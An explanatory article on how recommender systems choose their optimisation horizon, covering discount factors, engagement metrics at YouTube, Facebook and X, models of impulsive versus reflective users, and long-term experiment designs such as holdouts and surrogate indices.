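# Short-term engagement and long-run user welfare in recommender systems: choosing how far ahead the system looks

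## How a recommender works and where the time horizon enters

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user and in what order. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, give the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Shops, music services and dating apps also use recommenders. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually picks items without a query. Users can look at only a small fraction of what a large platform holds, so these choices determine much of what they see.

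Operators tune a recommender to raise some measured quantity, most often a forecast of what the user will do with an item, such as clicking it, watching it to the end, or replying to it. The system's horizon is the period that quantity covers, which may end with the current click or extend through the next month. Builders set this horizon deliberately or by default, and the choice matters because recommendations can keep affecting people after they close the app, as they pick up habits and tastes and sometimes come to dislike the app.

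### One request through a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) draws on the experience of co-authors who build recommenders to describe the basic design that most large ones share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, candidate generation quickly and roughly narrows possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. A ranking step then scores each candidate for this user at this moment. Many systems finish with re-ranking, which compares the top-scoring items with one another, for instance to keep a single source from filling the screen.

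X, formerly Twitter, has released enough code for outsiders to follow the steps. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a reply through the 2025 version, from an account with the blue checkmark to a viewer who does not follow that account. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and the rest from about 35 other sources. Filters remove the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the viewer has already seen. Other services attach information to it, such as the author's verification status and a score for how well the post fits the viewer's interests. A ranking model then predicts 15 probabilities, one for each kind of response (a like, a reply, a repost and so on). The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products. Because the post is a reply and comes from outside the viewer's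 network, the code then multiplies the total by 0.75 twice, which leaves 56% of it under the default settings. If the post passes a last round of filters, it can appear in the timeline alongside advertisements and suggested accounts.

The weights determine much of the policy, but the 2025 release omitted their real values. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights in the code, all with a default of zero, because X sets the real values elsewhere. X has since published newer code, in which a model adapted from the language model Grok ranks the posts, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). The weights became public in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* that a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost about 1, a follow about 4, a reply about 5, and copying the post's link about 20.

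Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. In an invented example, a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it; for post B the chances are 4% and 3%. Counting only likes and replies, A scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10, and B scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.17. B ranks higher in the feed although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it. The weights also don't directly show how much X values each action. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk through the same code, copying a link has a large weight partly because hardly anyone does it, and such a small probability would otherwise barely affect the score.

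Platforms score items on more than engagement. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces an illustrative formula that adds points for likely comments, shares and viewing time, and subtracts them for the probability that an item is clickbait or low-quality news.

The platform then records what the viewer does, even if they only scroll past, and uses the record to train the next version of the models. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models this cycle of recommendation, choice and retraining as a feedback loop. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how such a loop can reinforce itself. The system promotes an item, the promotion brings purchases, the purchases make the item look better than it is, and the system promotes it more. This can happen without anyone intending it. The log also has a large gap, because it holds no responses to items the system never showed.

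### Engagement, welfare and preferences

A *policy* is the rule a recommender uses to choose items based on its data about a user. In the X example, the models, weights and filters together make up the policy. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase.

*Engagement* means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, watch time or return visits. Stray and colleagues define it more carefully as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Designers use clicks as a signal because a click usually indicates something worth having, but in a given case it may not. *Retention* is whether and how often users come back over days, weeks or months. It takes longer to observe than a click and is closer to what a subscription business depends on, but it still measures only behaviour, and people return to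 things they wish they could leave alone.

*User welfare* is how well the user's life goes as affected by the system. Logs don't record it, and people who have thought hard about it disagree on what it consists of. Brown distinguishes what people spontaneously want from what, on reflection, they want to want, such as spending less time on their phones. If someone watches clips until two in the morning and regrets it, the regret doesn't appear in the engagement data.

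A *preference* is what a user wants or would choose, and a *preference shift* is a change in that, whatever its cause. Friends, age and the news all shift preferences, and a recommender may too. The term is neutral and applies both to someone who comes to love jazz through a music app and to someone who can no longer sit through a film.

### Three ways to train a recommender

In *supervised prediction*, a model learns from users' past responses to items to predict their responses to new ones. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) formulates the task as estimating the probability or expected size of an action, such as a like, a purchase or minutes of watching, given an item and the user's history. A separate step then ranks the items by these predictions. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes an earlier system of this kind, which narrowed billions of saved images and links to roughly 1,000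 and ranked them with a model of past engagement to maximize the number users saved.

A *bandit* learns from the result of each single choice it makes. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts has to divide the evening between the machine that looks best so far and others that might turn out better. A bandit recommender likewise shows some items partly to find out how people respond, which a purely supervised system is not designed to do. It uses each response to update its estimate for that kind of item and that kind of user, but it does not account for how today's item affects the same person's behaviour tomorrow.

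*Reinforcement learning* keeps the account open. It learns from sums of later rewards, and so it needs a description of how one moment leads to the next. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the usual one, a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a state, typically a summary of the user's recent behaviour, such as clicks per topic over the last hour and the last day;
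- an action, meaning the item or set of items to recommend;
- a reward, usually clicks or likes;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state after a given action in a given state;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

A policy trained this way can choose a recommendation that gets a weak response now if it tends to lead to a state with stronger responses later. The transition function represents changes in the user. The algorithm can exploit these changes without any concept of taste, as long as certain recommendations tend to come before a week of heavier clicking.

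A system's horizon depends on which reward it uses, the period over which the operator measures that reward, and how heavily later rewards count, so the name of the method is not enough to identify it. Reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0 optimises only the reward of the present step, as a bandit does. A supervised model can forecast a slower outcome, such as whether the user will return within seven days, and a system that ranks by that forecast looks a week ahead without reinforcement learning.

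### The discount factor

The last of these has a standard formula. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the objective for long-term recommendation as a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. At γ = 0, only the present reward r₀ counts, and the system is called *myopic*. At γ = 0.5, the next reward counts half and the one after it a quarter. For any γ below 1, the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is a rule of thumb for the effective horizon in steps.

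Suppose a system must choose between two videos. Video A brings 10 minutes of watching now and leaves the user watching 2 minutes in every later session. Video B brings 6 minutes now and 5 in every later session. (The figures are invented.)

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight on a reward 10 steps ahead | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.001 | 12 | 11 |
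| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 28 | 51 |

The choice flips at a γ of about 0.57 solely because the weight on later sessions has changed. Steps beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, for example, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and later steps carry the rest.

The length of time that a given γ covers depends on how long a step is. A γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of ten steps, which is ten days if each step is a day but may be only a few minutes if each step is a short clip. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) uses daily steps because it studies effects over several months. With daily steps, even a 60-day horizon requires a γ of about 0.983. Researchers also test a range of values, as in *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023), which covers γ from 0 to 0.99, or horizons from 1 to 100 steps.

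*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* also interprets γ as the chance that a user stays with the app from one day to the next, assuming that chance is the same every day. It works as a discount factor because a reward on day 30 counts only if the user is still there. If the chance is 90%, users are active for ten days on average. The model assumes that nothing the app does affects this chance, which keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out any effect of recommendations on whether users stay or leave.

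Some designers use a fixed period instead of discounting. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the goal as maximizing total utility over a period such as one month.

### How far the objective reaches and how long the effects last

A recommender with a short horizon can still affect people long after that horizon ends. The horizon is part of the system's objective, and a designer can change it by editing a number. How long a recommendation affects someone depends on the person and on what they saw.

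A myopic news feed might show a user an angry clip because a click is likely. The user clicks, and over some weeks comes to like angry clips. The next model, trained on data from those weeks, correctly predicts that this user will click on angry clips, and the feed fills with them. None of the system's calculations included later rewards. Researchers use the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases like this, where a learning system's outputs change its own future inputs.

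Kasirzadeh and Evans represent this as a graph. One arrow runs from the recommendation at each step to the user's hidden interests at the next, and another from those interests to what the user then does. They include the first arrow because what people read and watch may plausibly change what interests them, but they do not estimate its strength. The discount factor γ does not affect the first arrow. Setting γ to 0 only removes later rewards from the sum that training maximises.

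This combination of a myopic objective and lasting effects may well be the usual case. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), writing from Google, say that most recommenders of any practical importance optimise myopically for one user at a time, although the interactions that follow can improve or worsen later recommendations. They see this as a reason to use longer horizons.

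A long horizon doesn't help if recommendations have no lasting effect on users, because later rewards are then the same whatever the system shows today. A designer can also optimise over a long period with a model that omits some lasting effects. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, for example, assumes that each user's preferences stay fixed, though real users' preferences may change.

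Both short and long horizons have drawbacks. A myopic system gives no weight to next month's boredom, regret or cancelled subscription, so it can wear people out while every short-term metric looks good. A longer horizon counts the engagement lost in these ways, along with the effects of everything else that influences later engagement, including changes in the user. The 5 minutes a session for video B in the table could come from the user finding a subject they love or becoming more restless and easier to hold, but the sum is the same in both cases. Training on long-run engagement therefore gives equal reward for serving people well and for making them easier to keep engaged, and it will favour whichever yields more minutes unless the designer adds something that distinguishes the two.

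## Choosing the immediate signal: clicks, watch time and what each misses

The discount factor sets how much later rewards count, but a designer first has to choose what to treat as a reward. Most start with something the user does within seconds or minutes of seeing an item, because every item shown then produces a result and a large platform gathers training data all day. Each result also clearly belongs to one item, whereas a cancellation in March is hard to trace to particular items when the user may have seen ten thousand since January. Engineers can compare two versions of a ranking within days, though a quick gain may not last. Outsiders can also check such a system, because the first few items on the screen reflect its objective.

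*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out that watch time is a much denser signal than likes, comments or shares. Few people like, comment on or share a given video, but everyone who sees it watches for some length of time.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube designed its suggestions to drive views. Viewers decide whether to click from a video's title and thumbnail, before they have seen the video. YouTube conceded in a 2012 blog post that its system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for holding viewers, and gave cleavage thumbnails as an example. It switched suggested videos to watch time that March and began doing the same for search in October, when it summarized the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching".

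Under the new target, YouTube already credited a video with the time viewers went on to spend on later videos as well as the time they spent on it, so the horizon was roughly one viewing session. YouTube told creators that shortening a video to raise the share of viewers who finished it would not help, and that padding it might backfire. In the post, it also argued that people who watch more YouTube are happier with what they have found. Much of the later trouble with engagement signals comes from inferring satisfaction from viewing time in this way.

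*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes YouTube's ranking model, a neural network that predicts a video's expected watch time per impression. An impression is one occasion on which YouTube shows the video to someone. The model uses a small change to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, which is the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. In YouTube's version, according to *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025), each clicked impression has a weight equal to its watch time, and each unclicked one has a weight of 1.

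Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 50 people click and watch for 4 minutes on average. The ordinary odds are 50/950, or about 0.05. The weighted odds are (50 × 4)/950, or 0.21. The true average is 200 minutes over 1,000 impressions, or 0.20 minutes each, so the weighted odds come out very close to expected watch time. In general, for N impressions and k clicks with watch times T₁ to Tₖ, the model learns

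odds = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

while the true average has N in the denominator. The two agree when clicks are rare. If half of all viewers clicked, the odds would be double the true figure, and a feed that plays every video automatically has no clicks to weight at all.

Ranking by minutes per impression places the video described above higher than one that twice as many people click but abandon after 30 seconds, which averages only 0.05 minutes. But a model trained on raw minutes may favour longer videos, because a ten-minute video can collect more minutes than a twenty-second clip whatever viewers think of either. Researchers have tried to correct for this by comparing each video only with others of similar duration, or by treating viewers who reached the end as people who might have kept watching a longer video.

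Correcting watch time for video length does not reveal why someone kept watching. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that a person may finish a video because they enjoy it, it frightens them, or they are checking whether it is true.

### Facebook's weighted interactions

Facebook moved in the opposite direction in 2018, shifting from passive viewing towards active responses. Mark Zuckerberg said research had found that watching video passively was worse for people than interacting with friends. He also said he expected time on the site to fall. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report a second motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

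The new metric, "meaningful social interactions", gave points to each kind of response. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that in the first half of 2018 a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment earned 5, and a "significant" comment, which could be as short as five different words, earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Before that adjustment, a significant comment earned 30 points whether it thanked the author or insulted them.

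Staff had little more than a month to set these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write. The scale therefore partly measured what keeps authors posting. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the document didn't mention asking users about the content of the posts or comments. Many respondents put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough added text earned the full 30 points.

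The change worked by the company's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Accounts of time spent conflict. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, while a 2019 research note that Metz quotes lists time on the News Feed among the gains. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, they found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That November, a researcher found that links from BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and then found the same pattern when checking 13 other popular publishers and domains.

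A ranking weight affects what people produce as well as which existing items a user sees, and a prediction about one viewer and one post doesn't account for the effect on production. One Polish party's social media team estimated that Facebook's change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Both had an interest in blaming the algorithm, and Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. But Facebook's own surveys and click analysis fit the complaints.

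Starting in 2017, Facebook counted an emoji reaction as five times a like (Merril and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*). This weighting drew warnings from the start, and The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a staff member who expected it to lead to more controversial content. Facebook later cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and, in autumn 2020, planned to cut it to zero.

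Facebook's ranking also gave extra credit to posts likely to draw comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this credit for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg said he wouldn't launch the change if it lowered the interactions metric much. Facebook had adopted that metric as a stand-in for users' well-being, but by 2020 a drop in it could block changes that staff proposed to help users.

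### What Twitter's engagement ranking amplified

Facebook's documents can't be used to separate the effects of ranking from those of everything else that changed in those years, including whom people chose to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) designed an audit of Twitter to isolate the effects of ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order. The researchers had preregistered their main hypotheses and analysis.

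The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. A positive number means ratings were higher in the engagement feed.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
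| Hostility to the reader's opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows bear most directly on welfare. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the tweets selected by engagement ranking, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, the feed that increased time spent was not the one people said they preferred.

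Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such attacks made them considerably less common without tilting the feed further towards the reader's side. This is weak evidence about what a platform could do with all the tweets it has available, because each feed was drawn from only about twenty, half of them picked for engagement.

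The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one moment. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and people don't normally rate tweets one by one as they scroll. Other researchers, cited by Milli and colleagues, changed the ranking that people saw on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months. Engagement ranking can therefore make people angrier in the moment without making them more hostile in the longer term, as far as these experiments could detect.

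### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model in which each user has two selves to explain why people would spend longer on a feed they don't prefer. It compares the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips, and the platform to a host who takes the empty bowl as a request for more. The model assumes that the platform wants to make users happy but can see only how long they stay.

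The user consumes items one after another. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until its interest runs out, and after each item its interest survives with probability q. Staying also costs W per item, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self finds any given item irresistible with probability p, which the authors call moreishness, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item whether or not the reflective self wants to. A session thus has a stretch the user wants, lasting 1/(1−q) items on average, followed by a stretch they don't want, lasting p/(1−p). The expected session length is

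T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

and the expected benefit, as the reflective self judges it, is

S = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if S would be negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 0.947 | 19 | 19 |
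| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows are identical in the session log. Both changes nearly double engagement, but one almost doubles the user's benefit while the other removes most of it. A designer who keeps making changes of the latter kind sees sessions lengthen steadily until the user abruptly quits.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because the same qualities can make an item both hard to resist and worth having. If v starts at 2 and rises by as much as p does, the user's benefit peaks at a p of about 0.68, with 12 items per session. Up to that peak, maximising engagement helps the user. Engagement then keeps rising to about 30 items, at a p of 0.95, where the benefit is zero.

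The two measures can also diverge when the user isn't acting on impulse. Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, a short summary of the same work, describes someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video would solve the problem in a few minutes, but a string of confusing ones takes longer and so looks like greater engagement. He suggests using information from outside the session log to tell such cases apart. Surveys help, and so do return visits, because the reflective self has more influence over whether to come back than over whether to watch one more clip. If people watch much less of a type of content once autoplay is off, that content is probably moreish.

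The model makes two simplifying assumptions: users correctly predict how much good a visit will do them, and what they watch today doesn't change them tomorrow. Since preferences don't shift, the harm in the third row comes entirely from misreading the preferences users already have.

### How far ahead users must look to steer the feed

A user who knows all this might try to train the system by refusing tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this is worthwhile. In the paper's model, the reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to spend on it. There are two kinds of item. Everyone spends longer on the tempting kind, but some users get more out of the other. Such a user gives up a small reward each time she skips a tempting item, but the engagement-maximising algorithm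 gradually learns what sort of user she is.

Write r_b for her reward from the better item and r_a for her reward from the tempting one. Skipping is worthwhile only if her own effective horizon, measured in recommendations, exceeds

r_b / (r_b − r_a).

If the better item is worth 10 to a user and the tempting one 8, she must look more than 5 recommendations ahead to pass up the tempting one. If the tempting one is worth 9.5, she must look more than 20 ahead. A less patient user watches whatever the algorithm shows by default, and her behaviour then appears to confirm that the recommendation was right. The threshold applies to people whose group is too small to change that default, so the burden of looking ahead falls mostly on users with unusual tastes.

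Giving users an easy way to object lowers the threshold in the first example. Suppose the tempting item holds a user's attention twice as long as the better one, and she can press a "not interested" button, which takes effort equal to 1 on the same scale. The threshold then falls from 5 to 3.5. Pressing the button has to take some effort, if only an extra click. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each group behaves, but real users have less information.

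### How a myopic system narrows its own evidence

A system that maximises only the next click can narrow what it offers over time, because it learns only from what it shows. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows two items per visit. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth a lot to a few people and −1 to everyone else, with an average of zero. The user takes the better item or neither.

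Suppose one user in ten loves the niche and values it at 9. Under the model's choice rule, users respond on 84% of visits when shown two popular items, but on only 78% when shown one popular and one niche item, because most of them lose an option they liked. A myopic engagement system therefore shows two popular items, even though the mixed pair gives users about 16% more value on average. It then logs 84% of visits as successes, at the same rate for niche lovers as for everyone else, since they too choose a popular item when nothing better is offered. The log doesn't show what niche lovers are missing, so retraining on it doesn't change what the system recommends.

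Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts each user on a mixed pair and drops the niche item if the user's choices suggest no interest. Where niche lovers are very rare, a myopic platform loses 10.6% of engagement under the mixed policy, while users' value rises by 29.3%. At a discount factor of 0.99, the platform loses 0.12% and value rises by 53.4%. Looking further ahead nearly eliminates the engagement loss from exploration, because the loss comes early and the benefit lasts. Even so, at any given discount factor, if the niche is rare enough, the policy with the highest engagement never shows the niche item, because a click on something the user loves counts the same as a click on something passable.

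This model assumes that users' tastes never change. On a real platform, people's choices can also be part of the feedback loop. Milli and colleagues point out that users tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so over time even a chronological feed fills with accounts that the engagement ranking once promoted. People who adapted their content to Facebook's ranking weights similarly narrowed the range of content available.

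### Adding what users say

Platforms have responded to these problems mainly by keeping engagement signals and adding others. According to Fortune (2019), YouTube said it changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube later described one such measure, "valued watchtime", for which it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts their watch time only if they give it four or five. Few people answer, so a model trained on their responses predicts how everyone else would have answered. This assumes that people who ignore surveys feel much like people who fill them in.

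Survey answers sometimes contradict engagement. Viewers tell YouTube that it recommends the same video too often, according to Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, in a September 2026 interview that PPC Land summarised. His team tested a limit of eight showings per video but found that people sometimes click on a later showing. He said YouTube aims for long-term value to the user, judged by whether people return and feel they got value from YouTube, and that no single metric measures this well. The weight given to each signal varies by person and setting. Time spent may matter more on a television, and likes may matter more on a phone, where they are easier to give. He gave no figures for any improvement from using survey signals. YouTube's current help page for creators still includes clicks and watch time, under appeal and engagement, alongside a third group of signals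 for satisfaction.

X still ranks posts by weighted predictions of likes, replies and other actions. In 2021, Facebook began moving away from its 2018 approach for some topics. It said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people are to comment on or share political posts. Milli and colleagues say engagement remains the main target because platforms rarely observe stated preferences. They refer readers to a 2024 review of non-engagement signals by Cunningham and colleagues.

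Written requests may make stated preferences more common. Since October 2026 Facebook has let users describe in their own words what they want to see, and Meta, its owner, says recommendations can change within the same session. This comes close to Shirali's easily obtained signal, but Trattner draws attention to one difference. Facebook combines the request with its existing signals, so a user who asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one can't be sure whether the request or the viewing will count for more.

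## Measuring whether a short-term gain lasts

Platform staff usually test a change to the mix of signals used for ranking on a sample of users first. In an A/B test, they randomly assign these users to two groups. One group gets the new ranking, the other (the control group) keeps the old one, and staff compare average clicks, watch time or visits. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the new ranking.

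Most of these tests are short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities, who put the typical length at three days to three months. The paper also cites a 2019 survey of 13 organisations, where most tests lasted two weeks or less. A platform with over 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 tests a year. Its managers care most about results that take quarters or years to appear, but they can't wait that long for each decision.

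A two-week test can overstate or understate a change's lasting effect. People may try something because it is new and then lose interest. Other effects build slowly. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If that effect grows along an exponential curve, it will have reached only 28% of its final size when a two-week test ends. The test may also miss people who rarely open the app.

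### A gain that becomes a loss

Suppose a new ranking raises engagement by 2% for every user who stays, but each week it drives away 0.1% of users who would have stayed under the old one. (The figures are invented.) In week t, the group's total engagement relative to control is

1.02 × 0.999ᵗ

| Week | Engagement that week, relative to control | Running total, as a share of one normal week |
|---|---|---|
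| 2 | +1.8% | +4% |
| 10 | +1.0% | +14% |
| 20 | 0.0% | +19% |
| 40 | −2.0% | −3% |
| 52 | −3.2% | −34% |

A team that checked the results after two weeks would launch this change, because engagement is up by nearly 2% and only 0.2% of users have left. If 90% of users are active in a normal week, the team would need more than 400,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a loss that small. Weekly engagement falls below the control group's at about week 20, and by about week 40 the losses have cancelled out the earlier gain.

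Even a year-long test would not reveal the problem if the team divided engagement by the number of people still active. Those who left would drop out of the average, so the measured gain would stay at 2% indefinitely. The team has to divide by everyone originally assigned to the group. The example also assumes that the extra departures never stop. If they stopped at week 10, the change would stay 1% ahead.

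### Holdout groups

The direct way to catch such a reversal is to keep a small random group of users on the old system for months or years while everyone else gets the new one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how platforms combine these long tests with short ones. Staff decide on individual launches after one or two weeks, but they often judge a team's work over six to twelve months against a holdout group that received none of the team's new features.

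Facebook once removed several quality terms, including its penalty for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the holdout group's.

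Facebook's test of sending fewer notifications followed the same course as YouTube's. Sigerson and colleagues report that Facebook sent one group only relevant notifications for more than a year. Time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year, so a two-week test would have counted against the change. The effect also depends on who gets fewer alerts. Describing its work on Instagram notifications, Meta (2022) notes that many very active users would see the same stories without a daily digest, while others may be active because of the alerts and could become less active without them.

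Most of the specialists thought reversals like these were rare and overrepresented in published work because they make better stories. Microsoft's experimenters reported in 2012 that they couldn't find a case in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Changes in an effect's size are more common. A Pinterest test of notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. The main exceptions to the rarity of reversals were pricing, aggressive monetisation in games, and changes to content quality or relevance signals, which are a large part of tuning recommenders. The evidence that reversals are rare is thin, because teams tend to stop tests with very large effects early and long tests take a lot of resources.

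Some short-term gains last. Several platforms have kept groups of users on chronological feeds, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spend much less time on the platform and return less, even after months or years. Users in Twitter's group, which began in 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts per day. Ranking by predicted engagement, combined with the other terms these platforms use, therefore raises retention as well as clicks.

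To run a holdout, engineers must maintain the old system, and some users go without improvements. The new system also keeps changing during the test, so after a year the comparison measures the combined effect of many changes.

### Checking whether the users have changed

A holdout can show that two groups of users behave differently after a year, but not why. One group is still using the new system, so the difference combines the system's immediate effect with any change in the users themselves.

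Google's search-ads team faced this problem when it studied "ads blindness", the tendency of people to stop noticing ads after seeing too many poor ones. In a long A/B test, the immediate effect of a change in ads shifted with the seasons and with other updates, and even small shifts could hide the slow change in users. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with a statistical model. They changed the design of the experiment instead:

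1. In a pre-period, both groups get the same system, to confirm that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group gets a different system, for instance one with more ads.
3. In a post-period, both groups get the same system again.

During the post-period, both groups see ads chosen in the same way, so if one group clicks less, the cause must be what its members saw earlier.

A post-period can measure the change only after the treatment ends. To follow the change as it happened, the team added a third group, drawn anew each day from people who normally got the old system. Each day, this group and the long-term group both saw the new version, and they differed only in what they had seen before. In each of the ten changes the team tracked to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and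 then more slowly. The rate was about the same for all ten.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, traced the change to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, judged by the ads' relevance and the pages they led to. Google acted on the result by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the team says was good for both users and the business. A short A/B test could easily have favoured more ads, since each extra ad can bring in money immediately.

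The experimenters identified people by browser cookies, so their results may have reflected some peculiarity of long-lived cookies. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that such a bias would be unlikely to correlate with ad quality, and that larger changes in ads also produced larger changes in behaviour. A harder problem was the shortage of data for the model they wanted to build, which would predict long-run effects from early measurements. Each long-term study took months and provided only one data point.

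### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

An early measure that stands in for a later outcome is called a *surrogate*. The simplest is an early reading of the same quantity, such as two weeks of watch time in place of two months. Specialists told Sigerson and colleagues that this is often hard to improve on. A *surrogate index* combines several early measures. Analysts use data on past users to fit a formula that predicts the later outcome from early behaviour, then apply it to everyone in a new test. They take the difference between the two groups' average predictions as the long-run effect.

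This works only if a user's early behaviour contains everything about the treatment that matters later. If W is the user's group, S the early behaviour and Y the late outcome, the assumption is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Predicting a test's long-run effect from the first two weeks assumes that users who behave identically in those weeks have the same expected later behaviour, whichever group they were in. It also assumes that the relationship between early and late behaviour in the past data still holds in the new test.

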